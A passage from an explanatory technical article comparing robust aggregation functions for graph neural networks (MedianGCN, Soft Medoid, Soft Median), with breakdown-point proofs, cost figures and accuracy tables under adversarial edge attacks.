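| | Direct | 19.7 | 20.2 | 28.8 | 19.8 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
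| | Indirect | 67.2 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Citeseer | Clean | 71.2 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 72.4 |
| | Direct | 13.2 | 13.5 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| | Indirect | 52.1 | 60.7 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 62.9 |
| PubMed | Clean | 85.7 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 87.6 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| | Direct | 7.6 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
| | Indirect | 60.8 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 83.1 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

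MedianGCN was slightly more accurate than the GCN on all four clean graphs, which is a little surprising because the median discards so much information. TrimmedGCN's accuracy was within about 0.6 points of the GCN's on every graph. The two robust networks performed almost identically, as expected with $\alpha = 0.45$.

Both networks beat every baseline under direct attack. They had an advantage even with a single changed edge, which fits the breakdown argument. Even a node with only one neighbor has two genuine messages, counting its own, so one false message is in the minority. Results were more mixed under indirect attack, where SimPGCN did better than MedianGCN on PubMed and about equally well on Citeseer.

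Still, 31% accuracy on Cora is poor, well below the 55% that Kipf and Welling's MLP reached with fewer labeled papers. This is partly because five false edges outnumber the true ones at most Cora nodes, and no median is robust when most of its inputs are false.

### Attacks below the breakdown point

Li and colleagues' 2022 experiments are a better test of the median because they set each target's attack budget equal to its degree. A target with four neighbors has five genuine messages and receives at most four false ones, so false messages are always a minority. The researchers attacked 1,000 test nodes per graph after training and measured accuracy on those nodes. SGA, FGA and IG-FGSM all use gradients to choose edges. According to Ngo and colleagues, SGA saves computation by working on a small subgraph around the target.

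| Graph | Model | SGA | FGA | IG-FGSM | PR-BCD | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 13.8 | 11.9 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| | MedianGCN | 34.9 | 35.1 | 42.3 | 32.5 | 31.4 |
| PubMed | GCN | 4.0 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 2.3 | – |
| | MedianGCN | 52.3 | 50.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | – |

The median helps a lot against these attacks, especially on PubMed. But on Cora, MedianGCN still misclassified about two thirds of the targets under most of them, even though no attack had enough edges to break the median. The false messages could still push each coordinate of the median as far as the most extreme genuine value, and apparently that was often enough to cause a misclassification.

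MedianGCN did better on PubMed than on Cora in these tests but worse in Chen and colleagues' direct attacks, probably because the attack budgets differed. Most PubMed nodes have one or two neighbors, so a fixed budget of up to five edges easily overwhelms them. When the budget equals the degree, nodes with fewer neighbors receive a smaller share of false messages. The share is one in three for a node with one neighbor and four in nine for a node with four.

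### The 2026 comparison

MedianGCN is still used as a baseline. *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the paper's own method, RTA, on four graphs of Amazon products. Edges join items that customers often buy or view together, and the graphs have between 41,551 and 87,229 nodes, far more than Cora. The SGA attack changed edges at test time.

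| Graph | GCN, clean | RTA, clean | RTA under SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 56.3 | 61.9 | 56.7 |
| History books | 84.4 | 87.0 | 79.3 |
| Photo | 84.0 | 88.7 | 80.3 |
| Computers | 87.6 | 91.2 | 84.5 |

The GCN collapsed under the attack. MedianGCN was more stable but remained substantially below RTA on these graphs.

RTA aggregates with an ordinary mean but chooses its inputs differently. For each node, it retrieves five others that have similar text and are close by in the graph, and averages those. A false edge can influence which nodes are chosen but does not by itself put a message into the average. RTA also has better node features, because a language model encodes each product's text together with the text and known labels of a few neighbors, and is told in its prompt that some neighbors may be misleading. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the aggregation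 function, but it suggests that controlling which messages enter an average can protect a prediction better than taking a median over all the messages that arrive.

### No attack on the median itself

All of these results come from transfer attacks. Nettack computes its changes on a simplified GCN, and Li and colleagues computed all five of their 2022 attacks on a GCN or SGC, a GCN without the nonlinear function. SGA, the attack in the 2026 comparison, works the same way. GOttack, a 2025 attack that selects nodes by their position in the graph, was also tested on MedianGCN, but Ngo and colleagues criticize that evaluation for using fixed hyperparameters and no repeated random splits. Their own benchmark does not include MedianGCN.

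The evidence is also not fully independent, because Jintang Li co-authored the MedianGCN and SGA papers and both later comparisons.

An attack designed for a GCN is likely to waste some of its budget against a median. Nodes with few links and extreme messages are effective against a GCN, but neither property helps against a median. In the five-message example, a false message at 1.3 moves the median to 1.05, as far as one at 10 does. The message only has to fall on the right side of the middle in as many important coordinates as possible. An attacker who optimized for this could choose among many more nodes than the few dozen that GCN-based attacks favor, so the accuracies above are probably too optimistic.

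## The Soft Medoid

The coordinate-wise median passes a gradient to only one or two messages per coordinate, and it can produce a vector that resembles none of its inputs. In 2020 Geisler and colleagues designed the Soft Medoid to avoid these drawbacks. It is a weighted average that gives most of its weight to the messages near the center of the neighborhood.

### Problems with existing estimators

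Many estimators from robust statistics have a high breakdown point, but few suit a GNN. A GNN computes a new estimate for every node in every layer at every training step, which is fast only if a GPU can apply the same simple operations to all nodes at once. Training also requires the estimator's output to vary smoothly with its inputs.

Geisler and colleagues tried several candidates. Two took too much computing time: the minimum regularized covariance determinant estimator, which searches for the most compact subset of the data, and a coordinate-wise median that replaces sorting with a smooth approximation. Newer estimators designed for high-dimensional data failed to filter out many of the false edges, perhaps because a neighborhood has too few inputs. This is plausible because such methods often find outliers by looking for directions in which the data vary unusually much. Five messages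 with 64 coordinates each vary in at most four directions, which is very little to judge from.

The ordinary medoid is robust and needs only the distances between messages, but it copies one message and discards the rest, so the gradient reaches only that message. This lowers accuracy even without an attack. On the clean Cora ML graph, a network with the medoid classified 72.4% of nodes correctly, compared with 80.1% for the coordinate-wise median and 83.5% for the usual weighted sum. All three networks used graph diffusion, a preprocessing step that gives each node more inputs.

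### Definition and temperature

The medoid is the message with the smallest total distance to all the others. The Soft Medoid uses the same distances, but turns them into weights instead of picking a single winner. For $n$ messages $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$, it is

$$t_{\text{SM}}(\mathbf{X}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp(-D_i/T)}{\sum_{q=1}^{n}\exp(-D_q/T)}, \qquad D_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\|\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_i\|.$$

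The formula for $s_i$ is a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. The more central a message is, the smaller its $D_i$ and the larger its weight. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ.

At very high temperatures, every $D_i/T$ approaches zero, so every exponential approaches 1 and every weight approaches $1/n$. The Soft Medoid then becomes the mean. For low temperatures, it helps to compare two messages:

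$$\frac{s_i}{s_q} = \exp\Big(-\frac{D_i - D_q}{T}\Big).$$

If message $i$ has the larger distance sum, this ratio goes to zero as $T$ goes to zero. All the weight therefore moves to the message with the smallest sum, which is the medoid. If several messages tie for the smallest sum, they share the weight equally.

Because the weights are positive and add up to one, the Soft Medoid lies in the convex hull of the messages. The messages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a coordinate-wise median of zero, but their distance sums are equal, so their Soft Medoid is the mean at every temperature. Like the medoid, the Soft Medoid rotates with the data. At any temperature above zero, every message has some influence on the output, so the network can learn from all of them.

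Take the five clean messages from before, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with one outlier at 10 and $T = 1$.

| Message | Distance sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.2 | 0.131 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 0.196 |
| 1.0 | 9.6 | 0.239 |
| 1.1 | 9.6 | 0.239 |
| 1.2 | 9.8 | 0.196 |
| 10 | 45.0 | about $10^{-16}$ |

The estimate is 1.017, compared with 1.0 without the outlier. This shift of 0.017 is smaller than the median's 0.05 and far smaller than the mean's 1.5. The outlier has practically no weight. It moves the estimate only because the messages on its side of the group are slightly closer to it, which lowers their distance sums.

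Other temperatures give quite different results, and the outlier's position matters too.

| Temperature | Estimate, outlier at 10 | Estimate, outlier at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at 0 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 1 | 1.017 | 1.017 |
| 10 | 1.055 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 2.110 | 1.000 |
| Limit at infinity (mean) | 2.500 | 167.5 |

At $T = 100$ the Soft Medoid gives almost no weight to the outlier at 1,000, but the outlier at 10 still has a weight of 12% and more than doubles the estimate. Very low temperatures also have a drawback, because the estimate then depends on only one or two clean messages. At temperatures in between, the Soft Medoid is close to the mean of the clean messages alone.

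Geisler and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 50 points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution. They moved a growing share of the points to a single location. When this location was 1,000 units away, a high-temperature Soft Medoid had an even lower bias than the medoid. When it was 10 units away, a high temperature could increase the bias, especially with many outliers.

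### Why the breakdown point is one half

Geisler and colleagues prove that the Soft Medoid has a replacement breakdown point of $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$ at every finite temperature. This equals the medoid's breakdown point and approaches one half as $n$ grows.

To simplify the attack, they first draw on earlier work in robust statistics and take the worst case to be one in which all false messages are at the same point. Since the Soft Medoid moves and rotates with the data, they can place this point on the first axis at a distance $p$ from the origin. The short version of the proof also puts all the clean messages at the origin.

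Suppose there are $n$ clean messages and $m$ false ones. A false message is at distance $p$ from each clean message and at distance zero from the other false ones, so its distance sum is $np$. A clean message has a distance sum of $mp$. The ratio of their weights is therefore

$$\frac{s_{\text{false}}}{s_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{\exp(-np/T)}{\exp(-mp/T)} = \exp\Big(-\frac{(n-m)\,p}{T}\Big).$$

If clean messages are in the majority, $n - m$ is positive and the false messages lose weight exponentially as they move away. Their pull on the estimate is their weight multiplied by their distance. Since the $n$ clean weights add up to at most one, each is at most $1/n$, and the shift is at most

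$$\frac{m}{n}\ p\,\exp\Big(-\frac{(n-m)\,p}{T}\Big).$$

The factor $p$ grows linearly, but the exponential shrinks much faster. For $n - m = 1$ and $T = 1$, the product $p\,e^{-p}$ is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.034 at 5 and 0.0005 at 10. A little calculus shows that the most damaging distance is $p = T/(n-m)$, so the shift never exceeds

$$\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{T}{e\,(n-m)},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. With five clean messages, one false message can shift the estimate by at most $0.018\,T$ and four can shift it by at most $0.29\,T$. With five false messages, the exponent is zero and all ten weights are equal. The estimate is then $p/2$, which the attacker can make as large as they like.

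Real clean messages are not all in one place, and an attacker need not put all the false ones at the same point. The triangle inequality covers both complications. Let $r$ be the distance between a clean message $\mathbf{x}$ and a false message $\mathbf{y}$, and let $S$ be the sum of the distances from $\mathbf{x}$ to the other clean messages. Each clean message $\mathbf{c}$ is at least $r - \|\mathbf{c} - \mathbf{x}\|$ from $\mathbf{y}$, and each false message is at most $r$ farther from $\mathbf{x}$ than from $\mathbf{y}$. Adding this up gives

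$$D_{\mathbf{y}} - D_{\mathbf{x}} \ \ge\ (n-m)\,r - 2S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{s_{\mathbf{y}}}{s_{\mathbf{x}}} \le e^{2S/T}\,e^{-(n-m)\,r/T}.$$

The new factor $e^{2S/T}$ depends only on the clean messages and the temperature. Exponential decay therefore still outweighs linear growth wherever the attacker places the false messages, and the shift stays bounded.

### Why a close approximation is unnecessary

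The proof that the Soft Medoid inherits the medoid's robustness holds for any finite temperature $T$. It covers low temperatures, where the two are nearly the same, and also temperatures high enough that the Soft Medoid is nearly the mean for all realistic inputs.

Geisler and colleagues state the condition more generally in a lemma. Suppose an attacker moves just under half of the inputs to a point at distance $p$. An approximation of the medoid or the geometric median keeps the full breakdown point if the estimate divided by $p$ goes to zero as $p$ grows. This condition depends only on how the estimate behaves when outliers are extremely far away, so the approximation doesn't have to follow the medoid closely when they are nearby.

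Taken literally, this condition is slightly too weak, because an estimate that grew like $\sqrt{p}$ would meet it and could still move arbitrarily far. The Soft Medoid's shift has a fixed upper limit, so this weakness does not affect its breakdown point.

But the limit can be too large to be useful. At $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the five clean messages and the outlier at 10 give an estimate of practically 2.5, the same as the mean. The breakdown point is the same as at $T = 1$, although under the formula above one false message could shift the estimate by about 18,000. A practical guarantee would need a small maximum bias, but Geisler and colleagues derive no explicit bound for it.

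The NeurIPS area chair for Geisler and colleagues' paper repeated a similar objection from one of the reviewers. The analysis shows that it is hard to drive the aggregate to infinity, but robustness to attacks requires that small changes to the input do not change the aggregate much. The other reviewers agreed, but thought the paper's new ideas and experiments were sufficient for acceptance.

### Edge weights

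GCN messages have weights, and the Soft Medoid needs to take them into account in two places. Geisler and colleagues define the weighted version for messages with edge weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as

$$t_{\text{WSM}}(\mathbf{X}, \mathbf{a}) = c\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,a_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} a_j\|\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_i\|\big)}{\sum_{q}\exp\big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} a_j\|\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_q\|\big)}, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j s_j a_j}.$$

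The weights inside the distance sums turn the medoid into a weighted medoid. The formula also multiplies each message by $a_i$, because at high temperatures all $s_i$ become equal and the result would otherwise be an unweighted mean. The factor $c$ makes the final weights add up to $\sum_j a_j$, as they do in a GCN. At infinite temperature, $s_i = 1/n$ and $c = n$, so the formula becomes the GCN's weighted sum. The breakdown guarantee now requires the clean messages to hold more than half of the total weight.

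The target in the first section's example has three neighbors and one false edge. Its four genuine messages each equal 1 and have a total weight of 0.87, while the false message equals −3.4 and has weight 0.26. The GCN's sum is therefore just below zero. If the messages have only this one coordinate, the weighted Soft Medoid with $T = 1$ gives 1.03, which has the correct sign.

The result is slightly above 1 because the false edge raises the total weight from 1.00 to 1.13, and $c$ scales the output to this total. An attacker can therefore stretch the aggregate a little, even if the Soft Medoid filters out the false message itself. Stretching alone does not change the vector's direction. Making each node's edge weights add up to one prevents the stretching.

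The edge weights also change the effect of the temperature. With six messages of weight 1/6, the weighted distance sum is one sixth of the unweighted one, so $T = 1$ has the same effect as $T = 6$ in the unweighted formula. The temperatures in the network experiments are therefore not directly comparable with those in the five-message example.

### Computing cost

The Soft Medoid computes the distance between every pair of messages in a neighborhood. This takes about $n_v^2$ distances for a node with $n_v$ messages, and the total for the graph is the sum of these squares over all nodes. A node with five messages has a distance table of 25 entries, while the most connected node in Cora ML, which has 246 neighbors, has a table of about 61,000.

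Geisler and colleagues therefore use only the $k$ neighbors with the largest edge weights. Time and memory then grow with $k^2$ times the number of nodes, and the GPU can process all neighborhoods as tables of the same size. They set $k$ to 64 on Cora ML and Citeseer and to 32 on PubMed.

The Soft Medoid is much slower than a plain sum. One training pass on Cora ML took 41 milliseconds without graph diffusion, compared with 5 for the GCN. With diffusion, which creates larger neighborhoods, it took 211 milliseconds, compared with 7. Some other defenses were also slow. SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation, took about 120 milliseconds with or without diffusion.

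These times are acceptable for small citation networks, but Geisler and colleagues ran into memory limits in 2021 when they used the Soft Medoid on the much larger arXiv graph.

### Graph diffusion

An estimator can do little for a node that receives only two or three messages, because there is no clear majority to distinguish from an outlier. Geisler and colleagues therefore combine the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion (GDC), which gives low-degree nodes more messages.

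Klicpera, Weißenberger and Günnemann (2019), in *Diffusion Improves Graph Learning*, proposed GDC as a way to smooth noisy graphs. It replaces the original edges with weighted links to nodes that are reachable over several steps. One version uses personalized PageRank:

$$\mathbf{S} = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \alpha\,(1-\alpha)^j\,\mathbf{P}^j.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{P}$ contains the probabilities of moving from one node to another in one step of a random walk. If the walk stops with probability $\alpha$ before each step, the entries of $\mathbf{S}$ are the probabilities of ending at each node. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the value used in the Soft Medoid experiments, the walk takes between five and six steps on average.

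Diffusion gives some weight to almost every pair of connected nodes, so GDC keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each node or drops all entries below a threshold. It then rescales the remaining weights and runs the model on the new graph. A paper with two citation links can then receive up to 64 messages. The method relies on homophily, since nodes a few links away are useful only if they tend to belong to the same class. Klicpera and colleagues found that diffusion improved the accuracy of several GNNs on clean graphs, especially when few nodes were labeled.

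Diffusion gives the estimator more inputs, but an attacker with enough false edges can still control a large share of their total weight. The attacker changes the graph before diffusion, so the random walk can cross a false edge and collect messages from the nodes beyond it. If half of a target's edges are false, about half of the walks that leave the target cross a false edge on their first step.

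Geisler and colleagues report that diffusion alone adds little robustness. In their main comparison, the Soft Medoid without diffusion was barely more robust than the GCN, as measured by certificates, but they used a temperature of 50. The Soft Medoid is close to a weighted sum at that temperature, so this result is weak evidence of how well a lower-temperature version would work on the original edges.

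### Results under transfer attacks

Geisler and colleagues applied several transfer attacks to networks trained on clean graphs, and also tested the poisoning attack Metattack. On Cora ML, the Soft Medoid with diffusion clearly outperformed all the other defenses when the transfer attacks changed many edges. In the Cora ML results below, Nettack could change one fewer edge per target than the target's degree, while PGD and Metattack could change a quarter of all edges. The Nettack column gives the percentage of targets on which the attack failed, and the other columns give accuracy as a percentage.

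| Model | Clean | Nettack failed | PGD | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.3 | 18.1 | 61.2 | 38.3 |
| GCN with diffusion | 81.8 | 15.0 | 60.6 | 34.2 |
| RobustGCN | 76.3 | 35.0 | 57.6 | 35.9 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 81.3 | 25.8 | 61.2 | 41.5 |
| SVD-GCN | 76.1 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 49.6 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 1 | 81.4 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 43.3 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.5 | 78.6 | 52.5 | 63.6 | 45.9 |
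| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.2 | 75.8 | 61.7 | 66.0 | 47.4 |

The Soft Medoid helped most against Nettack. At $T = 1$, it matched the GCN's accuracy on the clean graph, and the attack failed three times as often. Diffusion cannot explain the improvement, because the GCN with diffusion did slightly worse than the ordinary GCN. But at $T = 0.2$, Nettack still succeeded against 38% of targets, even though its budget always limited it to adding fewer false neighbors than the target had genuine ones.

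The advantage against PGD was smaller. At $T = 1$ the Soft Medoid was only 1.5 points more accurate than the GCN under attack. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 increased the gap to 4.8 points but reduced accuracy on the clean graph by 5.6 points.

The trade-off was much better on Citeseer, where the Soft Medoid with $T = 0.2$ was 69.1% accurate on the clean graph, compared with 69.3% for the GCN. Nettack failed on 65.0% of targets, up from 2.5% with the GCN, and accuracy under PGD rose from 51.8% to 59.2%.

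Under Metattack, which damages the learned weights themselves, SVD-GCN did better than the Soft Medoid on both graphs.

In 2021 Geisler and colleagues tested the Soft Medoid again on Cora ML, with four attacks that changed 10% of the edges. Its accuracy was 75.9% to 77.5%, compared with 67.2% to 67.9% for diffusion alone and 62.2% to 66.2% for the GCN. This advantage is much larger than the one against PGD in 2020, even though the 2021 attacks changed fewer edges.

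The choice of attack loss, the error that the attacker tries to increase, probably explains much of the difference. Cross-entropy, a common choice, can waste much of the budget on nodes that the GCN already misclassifies. Geisler and colleagues introduced a "tanh margin" loss that concentrates on nodes near the boundary between two classes. They compared the two losses in PGD attacks that changed a quarter of the edges:

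| Attack loss | GCN | GCN with diffusion | Soft Medoid with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.8 | 62.6 | 68.8 |
| Tanh margin | 53.7 | 56.7 | 72.7 |

The new loss made the attack considerably stronger against the GCN but weaker against the Soft Medoid, so the Soft Medoid's advantage grew from 7 points to 19 without any change to the defense. The gap in a transfer test therefore depends heavily on how closely the attack is tailored to the undefended model, and a large gap may mean only that the attack transfers poorly.

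Before publication, one reviewer of Geisler and colleagues' 2020 paper noted that none of the attacks took the new aggregation into account, and that an attacker who knew about it could exploit its larger bias for nearby outliers.

### Robustness to feature attacks

The same reviewer asked how much robustness the Soft Medoid loses against attackers who change node features, such as the words recorded for a paper. Using certificates rather than actual attacks, Geisler and colleagues had found that better protection against edge attacks came with worse protection against feature attacks. The Soft Medoid's certified robustness to feature changes fell below the GCN's on Cora ML and PubMed, but on Citeseer only at $T = 0.2$. They also give settings that reduce the loss.

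A likely reason is that the Soft Medoid concentrates its weight on fewer messages. If an attacker alters a few words in one of many messages, a plain mean changes little because that message has only a small weight. The Soft Medoid may give the same message a much larger weight if it is near the center of the neighborhood, so the altered words affect the result more.

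## The Soft Median and large graphs

The Soft Medoid compares every message in a neighborhood with every other message, which takes too much memory on large graphs. In 2021 Geisler and colleagues proposed the Soft Median, which uses less memory because it compares each message with a single reference point. They also built it into a network that can handle a graph of 111 million nodes.

### Definition

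The reference point is the coordinate-wise median of the messages, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. The Soft Median is a weighted average of the messages, with softmax weights that fall with distance from $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$t_{\text{SMed}}(\mathbf{X}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\big(-\|\mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\| / (T\sqrt{d})\big)}{\sum_{q=1}^{n}\exp\big(-\|\mathbf{x}_q - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\| / (T\sqrt{d})\big)}.$$

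Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $T$ is the temperature. If two vectors differ by 0.5 in every coordinate, their distance is $0.5\sqrt{d}$, which grows with the width of the layer. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives 0.5, so a given temperature has a similar effect in narrow and wide layers.

At very high temperatures, the Soft Median approaches the mean. As $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the message closest to $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. The Soft Median always lies in the convex hull of the messages, even when $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ does not.

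For the five clean messages and one outlier at 10, the median is 1.05. With $T = 1$, the outlier is 8.95 away from the median and has a weight of about 0.00003, while the clean messages have weights between 0.18 and 0.22. The estimate is 1.006. Nearly all of the remaining shift occurs because the outlier moves the median from 1.00 to 1.05, which gives the higher clean messages slightly more weight.

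In one dimension, the Soft Median closely resembles the differentiable sorting operator in *SoftSort* (Prillo and Eisenschlos, 2020). A small change to the inputs usually leaves their order unchanged, so the sorting order has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and a network can't learn through it. *SoftSort* replaces the order with a smooth approximation that takes three lines of code, and the Soft Median corresponds to the middle position in the sorted list. The Soft Median avoids the heavy computation that had ruled out a smooth coordinate-wise median in 2020, because it computes an ordinary median in each coordinate and then only one smooth weight per message.

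For messages with edge weights $a_i$, the Soft Median uses a weighted median as its reference point and multiplies each message's softmax weight by $a_i$. As in the weighted Soft Medoid, a final rescaling keeps the total weight equal to that of the GCN.

### Comparison with the Soft Medoid

The two estimators respond differently to the number of false messages. The table shows their estimates for the five clean messages plus some outliers, with $T = 1$ for both.

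| False messages | Mean | Median | Soft Medoid | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 10 | 2.500 | 1.050 | 1.017 | 1.006 |
| Four at 10 | 5.000 | 1.200 | 1.067 | 1.021 |
| One at 2 | 1.167 | 1.050 | 1.025 | 1.086 |
| Four at 2 | 1.444 | 1.200 | 1.403 | 1.317 |

The Soft Medoid suppresses $m$ false messages at distance $p$ from $n$ clean ones by the factor $\exp(-(n-m)p/T)$, so the suppression weakens as $m$ approaches $n$. The Soft Median's factor is $\exp(-p/(T\sqrt{d}))$, which doesn't depend on $m$ until there are enough false messages to determine the median. The Soft Medoid is therefore better against a single nearby outlier, and the Soft Median is better against four. Both do worse than the plain median when four outliers are at 2, because at this temperature they still give nearby outliers considerable weight.

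The Soft Median also inherits some weaknesses of the coordinate-wise median, including its dependence on the choice of axes. At $T = 1$, the estimate for the messages (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 3) is (0.99, 1.16), but rotating the messages by 45 degrees, computing the estimate and rotating it back gives (1.68, 1.85).

A minority of false messages can also move the reference point to their own position. In the earlier example, two false messages at (1, 1, 1) moved the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1). At $T = 1$ the Soft Median is then about 0.73 in each coordinate, which is farther from the clean mean of 0.33 than the ordinary mean of all five messages, 0.60. The Soft Medoid does even worse, at 0.82, because each of the two identical false messages has a smaller total distance to the other messages than any of the three genuine ones, which all differ.

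### Cost

For a neighborhood of $k$ messages, the Soft Median computes $k$ distances instead of $k^2$. It also computes a median in each coordinate, but this takes little computation for small neighborhoods. The total computation therefore grows roughly linearly with neighborhood size.

On arXiv, with 64 messages for each of the 169,343 nodes, the Soft Medoid's distance tables have about 694 million entries per layer. At four bytes per entry, they take up 2.8 GB, while the Soft Median's distances take up 43 MB. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, so Geisler and colleagues discarded some of these and recomputed them when needed. They still had to shrink the Soft Medoid network to fit it on their GPU, and it reached only 56.7% accuracy on the clean graph, compared with 66.6% for the Soft Median and 70.6% for the GCN.

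### The breakdown proof

The Soft Median has the same replacement breakdown point as the Soft Medoid, $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, at every finite temperature. Both proofs rely on exponential weights that shrink faster than distances grow. The Soft Medoid proof uses the clean majority to show that a distant false message has a larger distance sum than a clean one, while the Soft Median proof uses it to show that the reference point stays bounded.

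When clean messages form a majority, the coordinate-wise median $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ stays inside the smallest axis-aligned box that contains them. A false message far outside this box is also far from $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, so its weight is exponentially small.

Geisler and colleagues prove only that the shift is finite, but the same argument gives an explicit limit. Let $R$ be the length of the box's diagonal and let $\tau = T\sqrt{d}$. Each of the $n$ clean messages is within $R$ of $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, so the denominator of the softmax is at least $n\,e^{-R/\tau}$. A false message at distance $r$ adds $r\,e^{-r/\tau}$ to the numerator of the shift, which is at most $\tau/e$. With $m < n$ false messages, this gives

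$$\|t_{\text{SMed}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\| \ \le\ R + \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{\tau}{e}\cdot e^{R/\tau}.$$

For the five-message example with four outliers and $T = 1$, the limit is 0.84. As with the Soft Medoid, the limit becomes too large to be useful at very high temperatures.

In the published proof, the distance between the median and a distant outlier mistakenly goes to zero instead of infinity, but the theorem is correct.

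### Two architectures

Soft Median GDC is a GCN that uses the Soft Median in every layer and runs on a graph preprocessed with diffusion. It has the same design as the Soft Medoid network, with up to 64 weighted links per node. Geisler and colleagues say that the Soft Median would lose much of its robustness without diffusion.

Soft Median PPRGo is designed for much larger graphs. In an ordinary GNN, each layer adds another ring of neighbors, so the number of nodes behind a single prediction can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Bojchevski, Gasteiger and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks with Approximate PageRank*, avoided this growth with PPRGo, a network that aggregates only once:

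$$\mathbf{z}_i = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}^k(i)} \pi(i)_j\, f_\theta(\mathbf{x}_j)\Big).$$

The neural network $f_\theta$ turns each node's own features into a vector. The weights $\pi(i)_j$ approximate the personalized PageRank scores that graph diffusion also uses. $\mathcal{N}^k(i)$ contains the $k$ nodes with the highest scores, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ contains the class probabilities.

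PPRGo computes the scores before training. The algorithm starts with all the probability unassigned at node $i$. It then repeatedly picks a node with a lot of unassigned probability, assigns a fixed share of it to that node and spreads the rest over the node's neighbors. It stops when every node has little unassigned probability relative to its degree. Since most of the probability stays on a few nodes, the algorithm doesn't need to visit most of the graph. On a graph with 12.4 million nodes and 173 million edges, Bojchevski and colleagues computed the scores, trained the model and classified every node in under two minutes on one machine.

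Soft Median PPRGo replaces the weighted average with the weighted Soft Median. This architecture also helps the defender because its messages depend only on node features. An edge attack after training can change which messages a node receives and their weights, but not the messages themselves. In a two-layer GCN, false edges also alter the messages that genuine neighbors send in the second layer.

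The largest test graph was Papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million nodes and 1.6 billion edges. Its full adjacency matrix would take up 49 petabytes, which rules out defenses such as SVD-GCN that need memory proportional to the square of the number of nodes. PPRGo can process a few nodes at a time. The available measurements come from attacks on individual nodes, which include running the model and computing its gradients:

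| Graph | Model | GPU memory | Time per attack step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products (2.4 million nodes) | PPRGo | 6.07 GB | 3.3 s |
| | Soft Median PPRGo | 5.58 GB | 4.3 s |
| Papers100M | PPRGo | 2.81 GB | 14.8 s |
| | Soft Median PPRGo | 2.85 GB | 14.7 s |

The Soft Median adds little overhead to PPRGo. Memory use was lower on the larger graph because the attack considered fewer candidate edges at a time.

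Soft Median GDC does not scale to graphs nearly as large. On Products, an ordinary three-layer GCN needed about 30 GB to train, so Geisler and colleagues had to make Soft Median GDC's hidden layers smaller to fit it on a 32 GB GPU. Its accuracy on the clean graph was 65.6%, compared with 75.1% for the GCN and 74.9% for Soft Median PPRGo.

### Results under transfer attacks

Geisler and colleagues computed the transfer attacks on an ordinary GCN. The results below are for the larger version of Cora ML, where PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges after training. They are percentages averaged over three random splits.

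| Model | Clean | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 64.5 |
| RobustGCN | 81.9 | 66.4 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| SVD-GCN | 78.1 | 72.4 |
| GCN with diffusion (GDC) | 84.2 | 67.4 |
| PPRGo | 82.6 | 70.0 |
| Soft Medoid GDC | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| Soft Median GDC | 82.4 | 75.2 |
| Soft Median PPRGo | 82.1 | 77.0 |

Soft Median PPRGo lost about five points, while the GCN lost 18. The Soft Median was slightly less robust than the Soft Medoid in the same architecture, and this also held on Citeseer and PubMed. Its main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer computing resources.

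The undefended versions of GDC and PPRGo show how much of the improvement comes from the estimator. On Cora ML, diffusion alone added 2.9 points to the GCN's accuracy under attack, and the Soft Median added another 7.8. PPRGo's architecture added 5.5 points and the Soft Median another 7.0. The balance is different on the large graphs, again with 10% of the edges changed by PR-BCD:

| Graph | GCN | GDC | Soft Median GDC | PPRGo | Soft Median PPRGo |
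|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 56.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 64.4 | 68.7 |
| PubMed | 62.0 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| arXiv | 23.5 | 29.7 | 42.0 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Products | 46.5 | 52.1 | 58.0 | 67.2 | 69.5 |

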